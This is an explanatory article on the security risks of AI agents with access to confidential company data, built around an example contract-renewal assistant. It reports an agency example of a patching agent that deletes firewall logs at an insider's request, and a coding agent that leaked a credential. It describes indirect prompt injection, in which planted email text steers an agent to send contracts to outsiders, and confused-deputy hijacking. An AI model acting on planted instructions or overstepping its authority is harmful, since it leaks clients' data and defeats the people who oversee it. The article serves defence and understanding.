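# The security risks of AI agents that need sensitive data

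## What is an AI agent, and why does it need sensitive data?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or emailing a customer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce all sell agents for office work, and much of that work depends on confidential information. An agent that can read a company's contracts, customer records and mail can do far more than one that can't. But an agent with this access can also expose that information, or misuse the systems that hold it, if an outsider interferes with it or it makes a mistake.

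### A model in a loop

People in the industry use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the steps, from "workflows", in which a programmer sets the steps in advance and calls the model at fixed points. At an Anthropic conference, the company's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that searches mail or sends a message.

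Suppose a sales representative asks an agent to prepare the renewal of a customer's contract. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model uses to decide what to do next. At this point it contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the representative's request. The model reads the context and requests a tool, such as a search of the contract folder for the customer's name. Conventional software runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context, including the contract, and picks the next tool. If the contract mentions a discount "as agreed by email", the model might request a search of the inbox. The loop continues until the model produces a finished proposal instead of another tool request, or until it reaches a limit the developer has set, such as a maximum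 number of rounds.

Nobody specified beforehand that the contract would lead the agent to search an inbox. Anthropic recommends agents for this kind of problem, where a programmer cannot predict the steps. The documents the agent will need are also unpredictable, so the company has to grant access before it knows what the task requires. Everything the agent reads goes into the same context, including the customer's email and the representative's instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

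### How this differs from a chatbot

Most people first used language models as chatbots. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on privacy in agents, describes how a user typed a question, the model answered, and the interaction ended. The model accessed no outside data and took no action. If it gave a company representative the wrong renewal price, the representative had a chance to notice before the customer did, because nothing happened until a person read the answer and acted on it.

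The arrangement also gave a company one obvious place to protect privacy, since it could filter the answer before anyone saw it. With an agent, sensitive text passes through many places before there is an answer to filter. Lahjouji and Colaco list the query the agent writes, the rows the database returns, the details the agent sends to a tool and the notes it keeps. The representative who asked for a proposal sees the proposal, but little of the searches behind it or of what the agent read and left out.

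Products now combine chatbots and agents. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can also run agents, and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes versions that work on a schedule and continue while the user is away. OpenAI's sales team uses one to gather call notes and account research and to draft follow-up emails. Customers can require such an agent to ask permission before it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet, but they don't have to, so a setting now determines whether a person reads the output before the agent acts.

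### Connectors, permissions and memory

An agent reaches a company's data through connectors. A connector is a standing link, with its own credentials, between the agent and a service such as mail or file storage. To set one up, an employee typically signs in to the service and agrees to a list of permissions. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and the agent's software sends the token with each request. To the service, the request comes from an account authorized to make it.

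The permissions can be broad. Many organisations that use Microsoft software keep their documents in SharePoint, and OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists the permissions for a live connection to it. One lets ChatGPT read every file the signed-in user can open. Another keeps the connection active so that the user doesn't have to sign in for each request. If an administrator turns on write actions, a further permission lets ChatGPT update or manage those files. Microsoft also has a permission that covers only selected sites, but it does not work with live search. OpenAI offers its own list of allowed sites instead.

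In this design, ChatGPT cannot fetch a file that the employee could not open. This limit gives less protection the more files the employee can open. Someone may have the right to read thousands of files but look at only a dozen in a week, and the rest stay private in practice because nobody has a reason to go through them. An agent can search all of them during a single task.

An agent's permissions are separate from its approval settings. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes approval settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", the broadest of which is available only for some apps and accounts. These settings control when ChatGPT stops to ask a person, but they don't change what it can access. To reduce that access, an employee has to disconnect the app or get an administrator to restrict it. Eligible users can also set up a ChatGPT task that starts automatically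 whenever a matching email arrives.

The traditional rule is least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom call strict adherence to it critical for agents. To show how organisations drift away from the rule, their joint guidance describes an invented company that sets up a procurement agent and, "to reduce friction", gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, then never reviews the permissions after the first day. This is plausible because narrow permissions may make tasks fail halfway, and the person who set up the agent will hear about those failures long before hearing about the excess access.

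An agent's context lasts only as long as the task or conversation, so many agents save selected facts to a memory they can read later. These might include the representative's preferred layout, the name of the customer's finance director, and last year's discount. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT's memory feature is on, it may remember relevant information from a connected app unless the app or source forbids it. An agent can therefore keep a confidential fact after the task that required it is finished. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that in systems shared by several people, data from one user's session can appear in another's. In the research they surveyed, they also found no control that fully meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to memory.

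### What counts as sensitive

Security specialists judge harm to information against three goals. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see or disclose information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people who need information can get it reliably and on time. In the renewal example, confidentiality fails if a competitor learns the customer's discount, integrity fails if someone tampers with the price in the proposal, and availability fails if the contract is missing from the folder on the day it is due. An agent that can only read data mainly threatens confidentiality, while one that can also edit, send or delete it threatens all three goals.

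No fixed list says which data are sensitive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has federal agencies grade information by the harm that would follow from a failure: in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, the impact is low if an unauthorised disclosure would do limited damage, and the scale rises through moderate to high. Companies apply their own labels, but the usual contents are familiar:

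- Personal records, such as health files, payroll and customers' contact details. A leak can hurt the people in them, and privacy law applies.
- Contracts, with prices and terms that both sides have often promised to keep secret.
- Source code, which can show a competitor how a product works and an attacker where it is weak.
- Passwords and access keys. They matter for what they open, so one leaked key can do more damage than a folder of documents.
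- Board papers, which may cover a planned merger, redundancies or results that the market has not yet seen.

Employees already put a lot of sensitive data into AI tools. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools at 222 companies in 2025 involved sensitive data. Sales material made up 14.5% of what went in, more than research (10.7%) or code (8.3%). Cyberhaven sells data-security software and has an interest in a high number, but it used its customers' own labels and left out customers who label everything sensitive. The count includes prompts and copied-and-pasted text, where a person chooses each piece of data, whereas an agent with a connector chooses the data itself.

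### Why the work needs the data

A model without access to a company's data can explain contract law or edit a paragraph, but it can't look up what a particular customer pays. In much of the work that companies most want to delegate, finding out what happened is harder than writing about it, and the records of what happened are in confidential systems.

Some evidence for this comes from the third report of Anthropic's Economic Index, which examined a million records of businesses' use of Anthropic's models from August 2025. The report compared how much text customers supplied for each kind of task with how much the model wrote. Across tasks, 1% more input went with only 0.38% more output, so doubling the input went with an answer about 30% longer. Anthropic treats long answers as a rough sign of complex work, and concludes that access to information may limit complex uses more than the models'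 ability does. It gives the example of a sales strategy for a key account, which might need the customer database and also things that only the account's managers know. The figure is a correlation, and Anthropic points out that some models do worse when the input gets very long, which could produce part of the pattern.

IT decision-makers also want agents to have access to company data. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise Content Emerges as Agentic AI Bottleneck, Report Says* (2026) describes a Harris Poll survey of 1,640 of them in four countries. In the survey, 96% called it important or very important that agents can reach company-specific content, but only 34% had formal standards for how agents access company data. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 76% of workers said their preferred AI tools lack access to company data or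 the context of their work. Neither source is neutral, since Box, which commissioned the Harris Poll survey, sells file storage to businesses, and Salesforce sells AI that plugs into company data. Still, the demand is hard to doubt because such products are already on sale.

Six security agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, conclude instead that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A company that followed this advice strictly would not use an agent for a contract renewal.

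### The contract renewal in detail

Vendors are selling agents for that job. Salesforce's *Meet Agentforce Coworker* opens with a customer who wants a renewal proposal by the end of the day. The agent reviews the support history, account data and usage, checks whether anyone promised a discount, and drafts the document. *Sales agent* (JStrauss, 2025), on Microsoft's blog, presents a product that combines customer records with emails, meetings and company files. Both companies stress that their agents stay within existing access permissions.

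The running example here is simpler than either. A sales representative at a software supplier asks an assistant to prepare one customer's renewal and send them the proposal. The assistant can send email, and it is connected to the representative's inbox, the contract folder and the customer database, all with the representative's own access.

| | Must read for this renewal | Could read with the same access | Can do |
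|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Messages with this customer, and any colleague's message about a promised discount | All the representative's mail, including other negotiations, personnel matters, password-reset links and messages from strangers | Search and read; send email, with attachments, to any address in the representative's name |
| Contract folder | The current contract, its amendments and the standard renewal terms | Every other customer's contract in the folder, with prices and special terms | Search and read |
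| Customer database | This customer's products, usage, support history and payments | Every customer record open to the representative, with contacts, sales forecasts and private notes | Query and read |

The "must read" column would be less clear-cut in practice. Finding out whether anyone promised a discount, and where, requires searching mail that turns out to be irrelevant. An administrator could fairly easily block the assistant's access to other customers' contracts, but separating relevant from irrelevant mail before the search is much harder.

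The assistant can act on the outside world only by sending email, but unless someone has switched on an approval step, it can send anything in its context to any email address. The company cannot simply forbid it to send confidential information, because the proposal has to contain this customer's confidential price. Sending that price to the customer is harmless, but sending it to a rival would be damaging. Lahjouji and Colaco use the term contextual integrity for the view that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it and for what purpose.

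## How does an agent widen the attack surface, and why do existing controls miss it?

The renewal assistant is allowed to send the customer's price only to that customer. Most of a company's existing security controls can't enforce that rule, because they check which account is making a request, which file is moving or where the traffic is going, but have no record of what the task was for. They were designed for employees, who open a few files at a time, and for conventional programs, which do much the same thing on every run, and an agent doesn't behave like either.

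An agent also adds to the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to influence a system or take data from it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance that includes the procurement agent, says that every component of an agent widens this surface, because each tool, data source and memory store gives an attacker another place to try. The agencies still want companies to keep their established controls, which stop many attacks, but each control has its own specific gaps.

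### Inherited rights and access control

Before a system opens a file or runs a command, it checks whether the account making the request has permission. The renewal assistant uses the sales representative's credentials, so it passes this check whenever the representative would, regardless of its task.

An assistant can have access to far more data than its task requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the representative's inbox holds 30,000 messages, 200 of them about this customer. The contract folder holds 1,200 documents, and the renewal needs four: the contract, two amendments and the standard terms. The representative can open 2,000 customer records in the database, and the renewal needs one. The task requires less than 1% of each, but the assistant can reach all of it, and so could an attacker who gained control of the assistant.

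The representative had the same access before anyone installed an assistant. The agent searches faster, but the larger change is in who can steer the account. An outsider who wanted to use the representative's rights once had to steal a password or deceive the representative. Attackers have long relied on such deception, but an assistant that reads incoming mail lets anyone who knows the address put text in front of the model at any hour, with no employee involved. Red Canary's *ai infrastructure*, a security company's account of threats in 2025, similarly explains that agents attract attackers because they run with elevated privileges and broad access and act on natural-language input that is difficult to validate.

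In the agencies' procurement example, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions over time. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker uses them to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", the usual name for a trusted program that someone with fewer rights induces to act for them. Each payment passes the access check because the company had authorised the agent to approve payments. This is a teaching case that combines several mistakes a careful company might avoid, but none of them is unusual.

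An agent that many employees share and that has its own account can be a confused deputy without any break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete those logs, but the system checks the agent's rights instead, so the agent does both. A shared version of the renewal assistant would raise the same problem if a junior employee could ask it about accounts that only senior staff may see.

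### Separation between systems

Companies keep mail, contracts and customer records in separate systems, often with separate logins, partly so that one break-in exposes only one system. The renewal assistant is useful because it combines data from all three in one context. Anyone who can read or steer that context can therefore get at data from all three systems without breaking into each one.

The combined data can also be more sensitive than its parts. A sales forecast reveals one fact about the company's plans. If an attacker also gets the lowest price any customer pays, from the contract folder, and an internal email about how far management will go to keep a particular customer, they know the company's whole negotiating position with that customer. Each system's owner may have rated its contents as moderately sensitive, but nobody has assessed the collection that the assistant assembles.

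An agent also accumulates credentials, because it needs keys for the services it uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the mixture of prompts, company documents and keys makes agent systems an attractive target. SentinelOne's *The Convergence of Cloud Secrets & AI Risk* explains that AI services often sit between customer databases, ticketing systems and analytics tools, so one stolen key to the AI service can give an attacker data from all of them.

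Many companies also run a gateway, a program that passes requests to several model providers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* identifies "credential concentration" as one of two properties that draw attackers to AI systems. Its example is LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that can hold the keys for every provider it routes to. Wiz also reports that 90% of the cloud environments it studied run self-hosted AI software. SentinelOne and Wiz both sell cloud security and benefit from alarm about these risks. But a gateway needs the keys to do its job, so the argument about keys doesn't depend on their statistics.

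Companies can also segment agents by giving each one a narrow job and a closed environment. In another of the agencies' invented cases, a company skips this. Its support agent sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts, and the company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. The agent checks permissions when it starts up and then reuses the results. An attacker who compromises the component can therefore call account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A conventional program with cached permissions would have the same flaw, but the agents make it worse because they routinely pass work to one another.

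### Data-loss prevention and paraphrase

Data-loss prevention software inspects files and messages leaving a company and blocks or reports those that appear confidential. It can use pattern matching to find text with a fixed format, such as a payment card number. It can also use fingerprinting, which breaks known documents into short overlapping runs of words, stores a code for each run, and looks for the same codes in outgoing text. A simpler method is to check whether someone has labelled a file "confidential".

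A language model can defeat all of these controls without anyone intending it, because it rewords the text it works with. Suppose the contract sets an annual fee of €184,000, with a 22% discount until 31 March 2027. The assistant might write in an email that the customer pays a little under €185,000, more than a fifth below the list price, until the end of next March. A competitor would learn nearly everything that matters from that sentence. Pattern matching would miss it because a price has no distinctive format, and text matching would miss it because it shares hardly any run of words with the contract. The label would stay on the contract file unless the assistant's software copied it to the email. A translation or a summary has the same effect.

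These filters never reliably caught employees who retyped a secret in their own words, but they worked reasonably well against the common accident of attaching the wrong file or pasting a page into the wrong window. An agent normally paraphrases, so the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that its message is safe. This reasoning is based on how the filters work and doesn't establish how many leaks they miss in practice. That number will vary, since an agent that attaches or quotes the original document can still trigger them.

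Newer filters use language models to classify messages by meaning, so they should catch some paraphrases. But the renewal proposal is supposed to contain a confidential price, so the filter must check which customer the price belongs to and whether the recipient works there. A company could build that check for proposals by comparing the recipient's address with the customer record. Doing the same for every kind of message an agent might write is far more work, because the rule differs each time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend data-loss prevention "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours", which implies that existing rules need to be adapted.

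### Network filters and approved services

Firewalls and web filters screen traffic mainly by its destination and type. They block known malicious addresses and services that the company hasn't approved, and some raise an alarm when a device uploads an unusual volume of data. The renewal assistant uses the company's own mail service, which every employee uses all day. A message giving the price to a rival goes through the same approved service as one to the customer, and is only a few kilobytes long.

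Plurilock, a security company, says an attacker's prompt to a company's AI gateway looks like ordinary use of the service because it is just text over an encrypted web connection, with no malicious file for a scanner to recognise. Filters have the same difficulty with outgoing text.

Existing controls can also miss an agent's activity because of where the agent runs. If a vendor hosts the agent, the connector may run directly between the vendor's servers and the company's cloud storage, so the traffic never crosses the firewall at the edge of the company's network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent's tools may operate outside the boundary that the company monitors, and that a compromised agent could use them to take data out quietly.

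A company can recover some of this visibility through the services the assistant uses, where both the content and the account are visible. The mail service can inspect every message the assistant sends, whoever hosts the assistant, and the storage service can log which files it opened. But inspection can still miss sensitive data that the assistant has paraphrased, and the logs help only if someone reads them.

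### Logs that show an account

After an incident, investigators can see in the mail system's log that the representative's account sent a message to a certain address at 14:02, but not why. The representative may have asked for the message, the model may have misunderstood an innocent request, or text in a stranger's email may have steered the model. To tell which happened, investigators need the context the model had at 14:02, which the mail system never held.

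This slows detection as well as investigation. In the procurement example, the attacker's changes look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent made them. Detection software usually learns what is normal for an account and flags departures from it. An agent may normally run thousands of searches and open a changing mix of files each day, so the software may not flag theft.

Recording everything the agent does, including its context and each tool request, helps, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe why such records are hard to use. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce enormous, largely repetitive logs. If several agents share a task, the records are split among them. Investigators also can't count on replaying the event, because the same prompt may lead to a different action the second time. A complete record of context also contains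 confidential mail and contracts, so the company has to protect the logs too.

Giving each agent its own identity and keys, as the agencies advise, would show whether a person or an agent sent the 14:02 message, but not whose instructions the agent was following. An investigator would also need intact logs, and the agencies' patching agent deleted the firewall logs. The agencies therefore advise running agents where they have no write access to logs.

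### Suppliers, routers and add-ons

The controls described so far all operate on systems that the company owns or rents, but the model usually runs elsewhere. An agent's software typically sends the whole context to the model again at each round of its loop, so a renewal that takes fifteen rounds can send the text of the contract out of the company a dozen times. Each request may also pass through several businesses: the vendor that sold the company its agent, the router through which that vendor buys access to a model, and the inference provider whose computers run the model.

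Add-on tools also widen the attack surface. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones, and that some tools load new code while running. The agencies also note that agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A company's review before approving an add-on covers only the version that existed at the time, so it can miss later changes.

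To control these risks, companies usually rely on promises from their suppliers. They send security questionnaires, sign contracts about how data is handled, and choose privacy settings. The strongest common setting is zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. A customer has few ways to check whether the provider keeps that promise, and fewer still if it has never heard of the provider.

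### Dragos's test of model providers

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports the results of a test by Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, the company sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. The secrets included keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every attempt to use the keys.

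Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could trace each use of a secret to the exact request. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could also identify the model, router and privacy setting involved. It used these links to map the paths that requests took between businesses. It traced about two thousand routes, several hundred of which passed through a system it could not identify.

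Dragos concluded that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create their own users. In the other two breaches, some stolen requests had the zero-retention setting.

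Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. That would explain why the setting didn't help, because it governs only what the provider stores after processing. KBY Technologies rightly treats this account as an interpretation, since nobody has published a confirmed cause.

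Data can also be exposed without a break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, some sellers offered the lowest price, turned on request logging and kept what customers sent. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's test servers. Dragos also found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without disclosing it, so even a company that had carefully vetted the router could have had its contracts sent to unknown sellers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

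In the third finding, systems at a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

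*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a more benign explanation for why some links were opened. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and had automatically visited some of them. It has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. Since Dragos did not name its lab, outsiders can't tell whether MiniMax's notice concerns the same events. Automatic scanning could explain why a server visited a link, but would not, on its own, explain why the link was in the chat.

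### What the canaries can't detect

A canary gives an alarm only when someone uses it, so this test can't detect an attacker who reads a stolen prompt but ignores the key, for example because they want contract prices rather than access to AWS accounts. The three breaches are therefore a minimum for the services Dragos tested, and the providers whose canaries gave no alarm may also have been breached.

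The signals also vary in strength as evidence. An attempt to log in with a stolen key is hard to explain innocently. A visit to a link is weaker evidence, because scanners visit links automatically, and Dragos recorded large US providers doing so after its requests. The results also don't show how common such theft is across the industry, because Dragos chose where to send its prompts. Without the providers' names, nobody else can work out their market share or repeat the test on them. The prompts contained no real customers' secrets, but Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied customers' requests too, since the providers handled both together. That inference is sensible, because in the late-October thefts the attackers took everything Dragos sent.

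Dragos tested the path between a customer and a model rather than agents themselves, but an agent uses that path far more heavily than a person typing questions does. The results bear most directly on companies that buy access through routers and resellers. Dragos sells security products, but other companies have since acted on its findings, somewhat to their own disadvantage. One router, OpenRouter, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter reported no breach of its own systems and is adapting Dragos's method to run the checks continuously. It hasn't said whether the providers it removed are the three that Dragos found.

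Several providers have disclosed leaks of their own. Together AI's *Security event* told customers that some prompts from June and July 2026 had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) traces the leak to an AI coding agent that published a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of customer prompts that Together AI had collected for testing. An intruder downloaded the prompts, including five decoy secrets that security researchers had planted. The customers' own access controls and logs did not cover that store.

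There were two more cases the same month. Ofonagoro reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) that a breach at Fireworks AI, which hosts models, exposed some chats from Notion, a workplace app whose users may never have heard of Fireworks. NEAR AI, which sells confidential processing, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in the open-source software that runs its models. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests, including those in confidential mode, as one server processed them. The intruder also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that lacked the confidential environment. NEAR AI has fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

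Dragos advises customers to choose their own providers and avoid reseller marketplaces. It considers buying directly from the company that runs the model the option with the least exposure, short of running a model in-house. For the renewal assistant, buying directly would cut the number of businesses that handle the contract to one or two, but each would still receive the full contract.

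## What is prompt injection, and why has it not been fixed?

An attacker may be able to get the contracts that the renewal assistant can read by emailing the sales representative, without breaking into a model provider. This attack is called prompt injection. It can work because the assistant reads incoming mail and the model can treat a stranger's text as part of its task. Researchers have known about prompt injection since 2022, but *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as "largely unsolved".

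### How an email could redirect the renewal assistant

The representative asks for a renewal proposal, and the assistant searches the inbox for any promise of a discount. Suppose an outsider has sent a message that mentions the customer and also contains text written for the assistant. The search adds this message to the model's context along with the genuine ones. If the planted text affects what the model does next, the assistant might open another customer's contract, change the price in the proposal, or send a copy to an extra address.

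Access checks wouldn't stop any of this, because the assistant uses the representative's credentials. The representative may still get a good proposal and have no reason to look further. Current models ignore many planted instructions, so a given attempt will often fail, but the attacker can try again by sending another email.

### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. It receives the developer's instructions, the representative's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the parts different authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat the result of a tool, such as an email search, as information rather than instructions.

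But the markers are just more input, so nothing forces the model to ignore a command that follows a "tool result" marker. The model also can't ignore everything after the marker, because then it couldn't use the email at all. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats markers and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

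Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of the markers internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles, such as user or tool, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify each passage's marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave four open models real users' messages marked as tool results. The probe put the probability that the messages came from a user at 76% to 88% on average, depending on the model, and the probability that they came from a tool at no more than 20%. If the models had kept track of the markers, the probe would have identified the messages as tool output.

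These models therefore infer who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, which an attacker can control, and much less from the developer's marker. In simulated attacks on agents, planted commands succeeded far more often when the probe rated them as user text. The four models are small to medium-sized, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof that no model of this general design can guarantee perfect protection. One step asks how reliably anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

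½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all, and a word like "should" starts with the same representation in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email.

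The proof has three limits. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the two sources overlap in the model's later layers. Those layers combine each word with its surroundings, which could in principle separate the sources. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee, not a model that attackers almost never fool. And it doesn't apply if something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

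### From direct to indirect injection

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes the first known report of prompt injection, in which the company privately alerted OpenAI on 3 May 2022 to a weakness in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, coined the term "prompt injection", as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) has acknowledged. The problem became widely known only that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the same name and explained why the examples mattered for anyone building products on the model. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also places the private report before the public ones.

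Goodside's examples were direct injection, in which attackers enter the input themselves. Someone might do this to make a company's support chatbot ignore the developer's instructions. The damage is usually limited to what the chatbot can reveal to that person or do for them.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an outsider with no access to an application could influence it by placing text where the model would later retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection. Their demonstrations included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. They also noted that attackers could deliver such text by email, and warned about personal assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and send messages. That warning was largely a forecast in early 2023, but the renewal assistant fits the description exactly.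 Only the representative gives that assistant tasks, so indirect injection is the main concern.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but Willison (2024) distinguishes them. Under his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two well-known threat catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

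The distinction matters to a company choosing a product, because a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still follow an instruction in an email to forward a contract. Forwarding contracts is ordinary office work, and it is wrong here because of who asked for it, so a filter for harmful requests would not catch it.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the operating system allowed it to write to the directory where they were stored. Tymshare's billing file was in the same directory.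 When a customer named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler wrote over the billing records.

Every permission check had worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence to write in that directory, but no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the customer gives the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer without the right to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler such a reference.

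The renewal assistant likewise acts with the representative's authority while reading text from people who have none. Capabilities could limit the harm, for example by giving the assistant a reference to only one customer's contract, but they can't remove the confusion. Separate parts of Hardy's compiler wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The assistant uses the same computation in the model to follow the representative and to follow a stranger's email, so there are no separate pieces of code to attach authority to.

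### Why the database solution doesn't carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. A badly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types SQL into the name field, the database may run it, which could let the visitor read or delete the whole database.

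Parameterised queries solve this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the placeholder as a value, so it won't run a name as a command even if it looks like one. This works for every possible input, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers will try.

In 2022, Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data separately. But within days he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" In April 2023 he added to his original post that separate inputs looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

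The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also moved away from comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre had earlier suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because it leads developers to expect an equivalent solution. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers had a distinction to enforce, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can try to train the model to prefer instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology has no such distinction.

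David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises companies to make attacks less likely and less damaging. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened with attacks on SQL databases. Those attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on the databases. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches.

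He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem. A model could in principle learn to ignore commands in marked data, even though it works by predicting the next token. But as Pant and colleagues argue, a finite amount of training can't guarantee that the model would do so however an attacker encodes the text, whereas a parameterised query gives that guarantee by design.

Unlike a database, which should never treat a customer's name as a command, an agent sometimes needs to follow instructions in what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from a web page how to use a piece of software. In the renewal, the customer's genuine email might ask for the proposal in a particular format. An assistant that ignored every such request would be safer but much less useful, so someone has to decide which requests an outsider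 may make.

### Could training or a new design create a boundary?

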